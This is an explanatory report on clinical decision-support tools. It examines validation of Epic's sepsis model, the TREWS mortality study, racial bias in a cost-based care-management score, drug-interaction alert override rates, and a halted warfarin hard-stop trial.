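The excluded cases are another reason to read the 60% with care. A complete blood count is a routine test that measures, among other things, the white cells that fight infection. Epic had found that version 2's scores were erratic in the first hour if this result was not yet available, and it recommended disregarding them. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count on file, because they had no usable score from before the onset. The number excluded depends partly on how fast a hospital can draw and test blood.

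At Michigan, the model could not score 30% of all sepsis cases. If it caught 60% of the rest, it gave an early warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis. Most of the patients it could not score were probably visibly ill on arrival, so staff may not have needed an alert to notice them. But a hospital that tells its nurses the model has a sensitivity of 60% should also tell them that the figure excludes these patients.

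Version 2 also performed better than version 1 when researchers used only the scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients with sepsis it identified, the score typically reached the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

Doctors' behaviour still affects the result in two ways. The researchers' version of Sepsis-3 identifies a suspected infection by orders for a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a case, and missing that patient does not lower the model's score. The alerts were also live during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, those orders could make the patient count as a case and the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they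 found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

### Repeat alerts and silencing

The positive predictive values in the table count each patient once, and an alert counts as correct if sepsis follows at any later time in the stay. Clinicians who respond to an alert usually want to know whether the patient is about to get worse. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold, and treated it as correct only if sepsis began in the next 12 hours. By that measure, 3% to 5% were correct, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

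Many of these alerts are repeats for the same patient. If a patient's score stays above the threshold all day, the software could raise 96 alerts, or three if a rule silences further alerts for eight hours after each one. Wong and colleagues found that such a rule would greatly reduce the total number of alerts, but it does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The Epic sepsis model may do harm. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston that had not tuned it to their own patients. At a threshold of 25, which Epic had recommended as a starting point, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers judged each patient by their highest score. It fell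 to 0.62 when they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, and to 0.53 when they silenced alerts for eight hours after each one.

Tuttle and colleagues think the last drop came from early false alarms in patients who did later develop sepsis. Suppose the software flags a woman at noon, a nurse examines her and finds nothing, and her condition worsens at six in the evening. The silencing rule holds back the second alert until eight. The first alert may still make the nurse more watchful, a benefit that AUROC does not measure. But a nurse who has already ruled out sepsis could also be reassured by the lack of a second alert, so a rule meant to reduce alert fatigue would lead to errors of omission. One remedy would be to allow a new alert during the silent period if the score rises much further, though this would add some alarms.

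The fall from 0.86 to 0.62 has a more technical cause. The method that counts each patient once used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. This left out false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay. Most patients without sepsis also went home within hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. Other studies that judged individual scores got better results than 0.62. The four-system study, for example, found 0.75 to 0.85 for a 12-hour window. Local tuning probably explains part of the difference, and the method of calculation may explain some of the rest.

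### One set of scores, three definitions

Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters. It then tested the model without showing anyone the scores, so the scores could not influence what doctors ordered. Dutta and colleagues compared the scores from 198,494 new encounters with three definitions of sepsis.

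Researchers commonly use Sepsis-3, the definition on which the model was trained. The Medicare performance measure is based on SEP-1, which requires organ dysfunction and signs of inflammation, such as a fast pulse or an abnormal temperature. The third definition, the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, is used to track sepsis across the population and requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

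| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Typical warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns use a threshold chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity. For Sepsis-3, this threshold was 9, at which the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters.

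Each row uses the same patients and scores, and only the definition of sepsis differs. By AUROC, the model did best on SEP-1, perhaps because that definition relies on vital signs that the model also reads. But the share of correct alerts was higher for Sepsis-3, which includes more than twice as many patients. These results would let a supplier quote 0.94 and a critic quote 5.9%, both accurately. For a hospital that wants earlier treatment, the most relevant figure is the warning time, which was under an hour and a half for the Adult Sepsis Event.

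Easy cases also raise the overall AUROC. In 68% of encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Doctors are more likely to be unsure about these admitted patients. The 2021 test of version 1 covered only admitted patients, so its AUROC of 0.63 is not directly comparable with the newer overall figures. However, version 2 outperformed version 1 on the same patients, which shows that the improvement is real.

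Dutta and colleagues also checked whether version 2's accuracy still depends on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the model's AUROC did not fall when they used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's accuracy may still come from clinicians' actions, or the patients remaining after this restriction may have been harder to rank.

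The positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold, so however strict a hospital makes the alert, most of the patients it flags will not have sepsis. That is tolerable if the alert sends a nurse to the bedside, but a protocol that gave fluids or antibiotics to every flagged patient would treat more people without sepsis than with it.

### TREWS and deaths from sepsis

None of these validation studies measured whether the alerts improved patient outcomes. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tried to measure this for a different model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which they introduced at five hospitals.

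TREWS differs from Epic's model in how and when it alerts clinicians. It places a note in the corner of the patient's record giving the reasons for concern, and clinicians can disagree with it or carry on with other work without responding. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the designers followed clinicians' advice to have the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This avoids some false alarms but gives up the chance of an earlier warning.

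The system raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about 7%, and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. That 38% is higher than the positive predictive values for Epic's model, but the measures are not equivalent, because researchers evaluated Epic's model by applying a fixed definition to the records, while the 38% is based on the judgment of clinicians who had just seen the alert and may have been influenced by it.

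The main study of outcomes covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the others. After adjustment for the patients' condition, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, or 18.7% in relative terms, which implies death rates of roughly 14% for those patients and 18% for the others.

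TREWS had flagged every patient in the comparison. The groups differed in how quickly a clinician responded, and the response was not randomized, so the study cannot show that the algorithm caused the difference in deaths. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* raises the same objection, but Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* treats the difference as the effect of the algorithm.

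Patients whose clinicians responded quickly could have survived more often even if the alert had no effect. Textbook cases of sepsis are easy to confirm and treat, while a patient with cancer, heart failure and confusing symptoms takes longer to assess and is more likely to die regardless of treatment. Well-staffed wards also answer alerts sooner and give better care in general. The researchers could adjust for the severity of illness in the records, but not for how puzzling a patient looked or how busy the nurses were. Clinicians may also hurry to the patients who look closest to death, which would bias the result in the opposite direction. And even if a fast response did save lives, some clinicians might have acted just as fast without an alert.

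Suchi Saria, who led the work on TREWS, also founded and runs the company that sells it. This is a reason to want a trial by people with no stake in the results, though it does not mean the results are wrong.

In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) credits clinicians' involvement in developing TREWS as a major factor in its better results than Epic's model, but acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their training data, targets and hospital support. Involving clinicians early is sensible, and TREWS's 89% response rate is unusually high, but no study has run the two systems side by side on the same wards.

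Randomly choosing which patients' alerts staff can see can separate the effect of the alerts from differences between patients, including differences nobody recorded. MetroHealth ran a randomised study of the first version of Epic's model in its emergency department, and sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses. Patients whose care teams could see the alerts received antibiotics sooner and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who had usual care.

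This result comes from one emergency department, a setting where the newer version, at least, has been most accurate. Still, it means that version 1's poor validation figures did not rule out a benefit. A model that ranks patients badly across a whole hospital can help in one department if someone there is ready to check its alerts and get antibiotics to patients quickly.

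## A care-management score that used cost to measure need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that offer patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found that one widely used score ranked Black patients below white patients who were no sicker. The developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, which it did well, but the health system in the study was using it to find the patients who most needed help.

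Health systems and insurers apply tools like this to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

### Two thresholds

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, who received primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software calculated each patient's score from the age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs in the previous year's insurance claims, and did not use race.

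The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If the score was above the 55th, the system sent the patient's primary care doctor some background from the records and asked the doctor to consider enrolment. Doctors got no prompt about patients with lower scores.

A score in the top 3% did not guarantee a place, since only 1.3% of the sample enrolled. Patients were nominated by score, but enrolment depended largely on how doctors responded, along with administrative eligibility rules.

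### From an accurate forecast to a wrong recommendation

The developers used total spending on each patient in the next year as a proxy label for need, because insurance claims record every payment but not how much help a patient needs, and sicker people usually cost more. This was normal in the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The programme was also partly meant to save money.

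Cost understates a group's need when that group receives less care for the same illness. Suppose two women both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. The first sees her specialists regularly and costs her insurer $12,000 a year. The second cannot easily get time off work, misses appointments and costs $10,200. From last year's claims, the model correctly predicts that the second woman will cost less again next year. The hospital ranks patients by predicted cost, so she falls below the first woman and some healthier patients who use more care. The resulting recommendation is wrong because the hospital treats her lower rank as a sign that she needs less help.

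In the hospital's data, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The study did not establish why, but it lists possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' biases. Leaving race out of the inputs could not solve the problem, because the spending that the model learned to predict already reflected the difference in care.

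The score also passed a standard test for bias, a check of whether patients with the same score later have the same outcome. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 the following year, and care for white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Counting places would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 19.2% of those enrolled, so a manager might have concluded that the programme favoured them. But they were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. If places had gone to the sickest people, Black patients would have received more of them.

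### The gap in illness

At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. Using earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

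The researchers then simulated a selection without the gap. They compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% measures the bias, and a hospital should not expect to reach it with a better score. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no score can fully predict. It also moved places only from white patients to Black patients, although some sick white patients were below the threshold too.

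### How much doctors corrected

UnitedHealth defended the score partly by pointing to human review. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company called the score one of many elements used to choose patients, "including most importantly, the doctor's expertise". Doctors might well have known which of their patients were sicker than their scores indicated.

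Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing the patients who enrolled with the patients four simulated rules would have chosen for the same number of places.

| How patients got a place | Share who were Black | Share of the sample's chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
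| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The study concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may overstate the correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant. The last column shows that enrolled patients had no more chronic conditions in total than a random draw of patients from the same score bands would have had.

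Doctors may have had good reasons for some of these choices. The simulations left out administrative rules and other human factors, and a doctor might reasonably choose a patient with two badly controlled illnesses over one with five stable ones. But at least at this hospital, doctors' knowledge of their patients did not correct the score's errors to the extent that UnitedHealth's defence required.

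A doctor who considers one patient at a time can hardly detect a skewed ranking. Suppose a doctor has 25 patients with very high scores, three of them Black. The number of illnesses varies a lot from patient to patient, so an average difference of one condition between the Black patients and the others could easily be chance. The researchers could see the pattern because they had data on the race of nearly 50,000 patients and measures of their health separate from the score.

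Each recommendation may also look right on its own. A white patient with four chronic conditions is ill and could well benefit from a nurse's help, so a doctor has no reason to refuse. The mistake is that a sicker patient, who may be under another doctor, did not get the place. If the sicker patient's score is below the 55th percentile, their doctor never gets a prompt about them, which can lead to an error of omission.

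Doctors also need to know what the score measures. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have realised that a Black patient's low score could result from undertreatment. Knowing this would help, though a doctor would still have to guess how much to adjust each score. The third row of the table suggests a more practical remedy. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each score band would have removed much of the bias, but doctors would have needed a second ranking.

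### Retraining on other labels

The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and changing only the label. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of top 3% who were Black | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
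| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which was also sicker overall. This group accounted for less of the spending, which is a drawback for an organisation that runs the programme to save money. Predicting avoidable cost is a plausible compromise, because these programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital.

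The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The bias was therefore not limited to one hospital. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

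This is good evidence that the choice of label caused most of the problem. But it comes from recalculating scores on existing data, so it does not show that any patient received better care. Some improvement was also predictable, because the new label included health and the researchers judged the result by a measure of health.

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, telling it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, but the researchers attributed its bias to the use of cost as a measure of need.

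### Work on proxy labels since 2019

Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. To find it, a hospital needs a second measure of what it cares about. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing decision-support systems before use, requires this measure to be independent of the training label and to come from outside the data used to build the model. Its examples are nurses' ratings of how ill patients are, triage severity, and deaths after discharge. By this standard, a hospital could not use the number of chronic conditions to check a score trained to predict that number.

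A count of diagnoses is also a proxy for illness, and it misses illnesses that no doctor has tested for. If Black patients at the hospital were underdiagnosed, the true gap in illness was larger than the recorded gap of one condition, and a model retrained on diagnoses would keep some of the bias. Definitions of sepsis that depend on what doctors ordered have a similar weakness, as would a forecast of nursing-home stays based on how long past patients were allowed to remain.

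*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) proposes a statistical correction that estimates how likely a person would be to receive a diagnosis if their group were diagnosed at the same rate as a reference group. In simulations, the true number of cases in the underdiagnosed group was 1.34 times the number an uncorrected model predicted. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.02. In a prediction model applied to patients without diabetes, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01. Someone still has to choose a reference group whose diagnosis rate is a sensible standard.

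*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for screening labels before building a full model. The test estimates how much data a neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the estimates differ between Black and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk, the label may be picking out different kinds of patients in each group. The researchers applied the test to 1,024 patient records from the care-management case, about 3% of those available. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was chronic conditions.

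Such a test is easy enough to run early in development. But the researchers tried it on a case where the answer was already known. Similar high-risk groups do not prove that a label measures need, because the label could miss the same kind of illness in both groups.

Another option is to keep predicting cost and adjust the result. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested this on the formula that sets Medicare's payments to private insurance plans. They estimated how much patients in minority groups would have cost if they had used care the way white patients of similar age and health in the same county did. For Black patients, this came to an extra $518 a year. Building these amounts into the formula raised its average error of $8,359 by at most $21. The formula sets payments and does not select patients, so the extra money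 would help these groups only if plans spent it on their care.

California is taking a more direct approach in Medi-Cal, its public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes software that sorts members into low, medium-rising and high-risk tiers each month. Some of its models predict hospital visits and other adverse events, while others identify adults and children who are likely to go without recommended care despite known health risks. A member's overall tier is generally the highest that any of these models assigns, so low use of care can itself put someone in the high-risk tier, whereas it would have lowered their priority under the 2019 score.

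The department also checked the tiers by race, ethnicity, language, age and sex before choosing the thresholds. The thresholds it chose met its fairness standard in all but one subgroup of adults and one of children. From January 2027, Medi-Cal's managed care plans must use the tiers to decide which members to contact first and to help plan their care, according to the department's *About RSST*.

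The software still relies on insurance claims and enrolment data, so it may overlook a person whose illness no doctor has diagnosed. The department also aimed to put no more than about 10% of members in the high-risk tier, to match what the plans can handle. In tests on adults, about 57% of those in the tier went on to have one of the outcomes the software predicts, which is a high positive predictive value for such a tool. But the sensitivity was only 23%, so more than three-quarters of the adults who had such an outcome were outside the tier, and a plan's staff would not find them even by reviewing the high-risk list carefully.

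## Drug-interaction alerts and the trial of a near hard stop

A drug alert should be easier for a doctor to judge than a care-management score, because it concerns one order for one patient and the prescriber often knows why the warning does or does not apply. Prescribers override most drug alerts. Two Philadelphia hospitals tried making one alert very hard to override, and an ethics board stopped the experiment after patients had waited days for drugs they needed.

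### How the software checks an order

When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the data on file. The interaction check searches a database for each pairing of the new drug with one the patient already takes, so adding a tenth drug requires nine look-ups. Other rules compare the order with recorded allergies, dose limits and laboratory results. Kidney function results are especially important because failing kidneys clear many drugs slowly. Typical systems also suggest a default dose, route and frequency, according to PSNet.

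Designers tend to define a match broadly so that the software misses little. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama. The software there raises an alert if the new drug is the recorded allergen, belongs to the same class, or belongs to a group in which cross-reactions are possible. A recorded allergy to morphine therefore triggers a warning about codeine. Of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, only 9.7% were for the recorded allergen itself.

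Interaction checks also need a time window within which two drugs count as overlapping. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024), a study from University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, attributes some false alerts to windows that are fixed and too broad.

### Correct rules and useless warnings

An alert can be correct about the drugs but irrelevant to the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. The software displayed 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists working in pairs checked all 609 alerts that the software rated severe and 38 alerts about duplicate prescriptions. They judged the content of 535 of these 647 alerts (83%) correct, but only 105 (16%) both correct and relevant to the patient.

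In many of the other cases, staff had already dealt with the problem. The software warned about the diabetes drug sitagliptin in patients with weak kidneys without checking the dose, so the alert appeared even when the doctor had already lowered the dose. It also flagged calcium with the thyroid hormone levothyroxine when staff had scheduled the two at different times of day. The pharmacists judged relevance fairly strictly. For example, candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the pharmacists rated that alert irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. Potassium that is normal today could still rise next week, so some doctors might want the reminder anyway.

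In Kusterbeck (2023), *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?*, two American specialists in decision support give further reasons. Dean Sittig says that most alerts ignore how the patient takes the drug, so a skin cream can set off a warning meant for tablets. The data may also be incomplete because the patient has stopped one of the drugs and nobody has updated the list. David Bates adds that the patient may have taken the pair before without trouble, or may be near the end of life. A warning that morphine and a sedative can together slow breathing is correct, but a dying patient's doctors may have accepted that risk to keep the patient comfortable, and the system may not capture that aim of care.

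The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child with a kidney disorder who was taking potassium supplements. A high-severity alert correctly reported that the dose exceeded the daily maximum. But the child was losing potassium in the urine, and the high dose was part of a specialist's plan.

### Override rates and the quality of overrides

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. Staff at the Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of their allergy alerts.

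The share of overrides that reviewers judge appropriate varies far more. It ranged from 29% to 100% in the studies that AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* cites, depending largely on the type of alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to more than 90%.

Doctors can have a high override rate whether they prescribe very well or carelessly. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts matter, slightly more than in Erlangen, and doctors override 80. They may have read every alert and dismissed only the 80 useless ones. Or they may have dismissed 80 at random, including about 16 of the 20 that mattered. A low override rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since a doctor who obeyed every alert would have cut the potassium dose of the child with the kidney disorder.

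*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 37 of 949 (4%) for those who had not. They evidently considered the patient's history, although having taken a drug before does not prove that it is safe to continue.

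The Alabama figures are harder to interpret. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before, which gave doctors a plausible reason to override the alert. But staff overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. If doctors were weighing each warning, the gap would probably be larger, unless patients had also tolerated the drugs in most of the serious cases. The recorded reasons are little help, because physicians told the researchers that they often pick a meaningless one, such as the default. The most common recorded reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which doesn't fit an allergy warning well.

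*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) quotes one clinician who said that staff did not rely on the hospital's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved".

The benefit of interaction alerts to patients is also uncertain. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce deaths or the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate for harmful interactions was too imprecise to rule out either a 44% reduction in the odds or a 34% increase. AHRQ is more positive about drug-related decision support as a whole, finding moderate evidence that it reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries.

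### The warfarin trial

If doctors dismiss alerts too easily, an obvious remedy is to make them harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial that began in August 2006. They chose a warning that clearly matters, the one against combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic slows its breakdown, so patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

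*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned any prescriber who combined the drugs, as was already the practice. In the other group, the software blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

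The message's instructions depended on which drug the doctor ordered second. Doctors adding warfarin were instructed to stop the antibiotic, after which the warfarin order would go through. Doctors adding the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy if they thought the need was urgent. The software accepted only one exception, for patients who needed the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Prescribers used that exception for seven alerts. The researchers called the block a "nearly" hard stop because of the phone call and the exception.

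| | Near hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The block had a large effect on prescribing. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians in the intervention group were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The share of orders that clinicians repeated fell by about half, from 86.5% to 43%. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

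The researchers also checked every month for patients whose treatment had suffered, and found four in the intervention group. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get the preventive antibiotic they should have had. Two more went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial after six months, about a month early. According to Penn Medicine, the board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from a control group would be unethical.

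Four delays among 52 patients is a high rate, about one in 13. But the trial can't show whether the block did more harm than good, because the researchers did not establish how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge this. The block's harms were also easier to see than its benefits, since a missing prescription is visible in the chart, unlike a bleed that was prevented. The board's decision is still understandable, because it could see that patients were missing treatment and the hospitals already had another way to warn doctors.

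The researchers counted an alert as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so giving up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed would have counted as a success. This flaw matters for anyone who evaluates alerts by how often clinicians comply.

After the trial, the two hospitals relied on the pharmacist's call. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs. For some of them this was appropriate, for instance because they had HIV.

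### Blocking as a form of action

When a block is wrong, the patient goes without the drug until someone finds a way around it. An alert with no override is not advice-only, even if the software can't prescribe or administer anything, because it can withhold a drug, which is a treatment decision. If a hard stop had blocked doses above the standard maximum, the child with the kidney disorder would have received too little potassium until someone changed the rule or found another way to place the order.

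The Philadelphia block allowed human review, but the prescriber had to start it. A busy resident might put off the call, or assume that "prohibited" allowed no exceptions. In the control group, the pharmacist called the prescriber, and the order stood unless the prescriber changed it.

Blocking an order makes sense when no patient could need it. Vincristine, a cancer drug, has no medical use in the spinal canal and is nearly always fatal when injected there. Few drug interactions are so clear-cut. Warfarin and this antibiotic have one of the best-established interactions, yet the hospitals had patients who needed both.

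### Grades of interruption

Several alert designs fall between a note in a side panel and a hard stop. They differ mainly in what happens if nobody responds.

| Design | What the prescriber has to do | If nobody responds | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive note | Nothing | The order goes ahead | People overlook it |
| Interruptive alert | Close the alert | The order waits for a click | People close it by habit |
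| Required reason | Select or type a reason | The order waits for a reason | People enter false or meaningless reasons |
| Second person's approval | Convince a colleague, often a pharmacist | The order waits, or goes ahead after a time limit | Delay, or a review in name only |
| Hard stop | Change or abandon the order | The patient does not get the drug | Exceptions have no way through |

Hospitals and researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that demands a response. A Yale review, described in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, uses it for both absolute blocks and blocks that a third party can lift. By the review's definition, the Philadelphia alert was a hard stop for most orders. In the table above, the alert is closest to a second person's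 approval.

Stronger interruptions usually change behaviour more. In the Yale review, hard stops outperformed alerts that users could dismiss in three of four direct comparisons, but no study compared how many patients came to harm. AHRQ cites a separate randomised trial in which dismissible alerts about drugs that interact with warfarin had no effect on prescribing. Strong interruptions also encourage workarounds. In one study in the Yale review, clinicians avoided a note template because it contained hard stops. In another, researchers suspected users of entering false data to stay below the threshold for an alert. False entries can cause harm later because other rules and clinicians rely on the same record.

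A Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat diseases uses several of these designs side by side. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's rules flagged in 2024. Doctors could ignore a reminder. After a warning, they had to revise the prescription or give a reason for keeping it, and at the mandatory level they had to revise it. The share of flagged prescriptions that doctors did not go on to issue was 1% for reminders, 54% for warnings and 97% at the mandatory level.

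Interruption explains only part of that difference, because the alert levels covered different problems. The hospital had downgraded alerts about questionable indications, where the recorded diagnosis did not match the drug, to reminders. Doctors probably had better reason to ignore these than to ignore alerts about a wrong dose.

When pharmacists were online, the hospital also sent them any flagged prescription that a doctor had chosen to keep and justify. If no pharmacist responded within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription. Pharmacists ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 reviews, about a fifth, so the software issued, or could have issued, those prescriptions without a response. Pharmacists objected to 220 of the remaining prescriptions, and doctors rejected 60 of those objections by giving another reason. All but two of those 60 prescriptions went ahead. The time limit prevents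 the kind of delay that ended the Philadelphia trial, but 30 seconds allows only a quick look, and prescriptions that nobody has checked go through just as approved ones do.

### Filtering alerts and what filters miss

Hospitals can also show fewer alerts. Before launch, Erlangen switched off 12 of the 19 types of check in its software and made three more available only on request. Even so, the median patient had nine alerts on file.

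The pharmacists there also reviewed each patient's medication themselves. On ward rounds covering 150 patients, they made 244 suggestions, of which 158 (65%) were unrelated to any alert. About half of the 158 concerned the choice of drug, including needed treatments that nobody had prescribed. An interaction check cannot catch these omissions because it runs only when a drug is ordered. Some of the other problems might have triggered an alert if the hospital had left more checks on. Doctors accepted 92% of the pharmacists' suggestions, far more than they usually accept from software, probably because a colleague who knew the patient had already discarded the irrelevant warnings.

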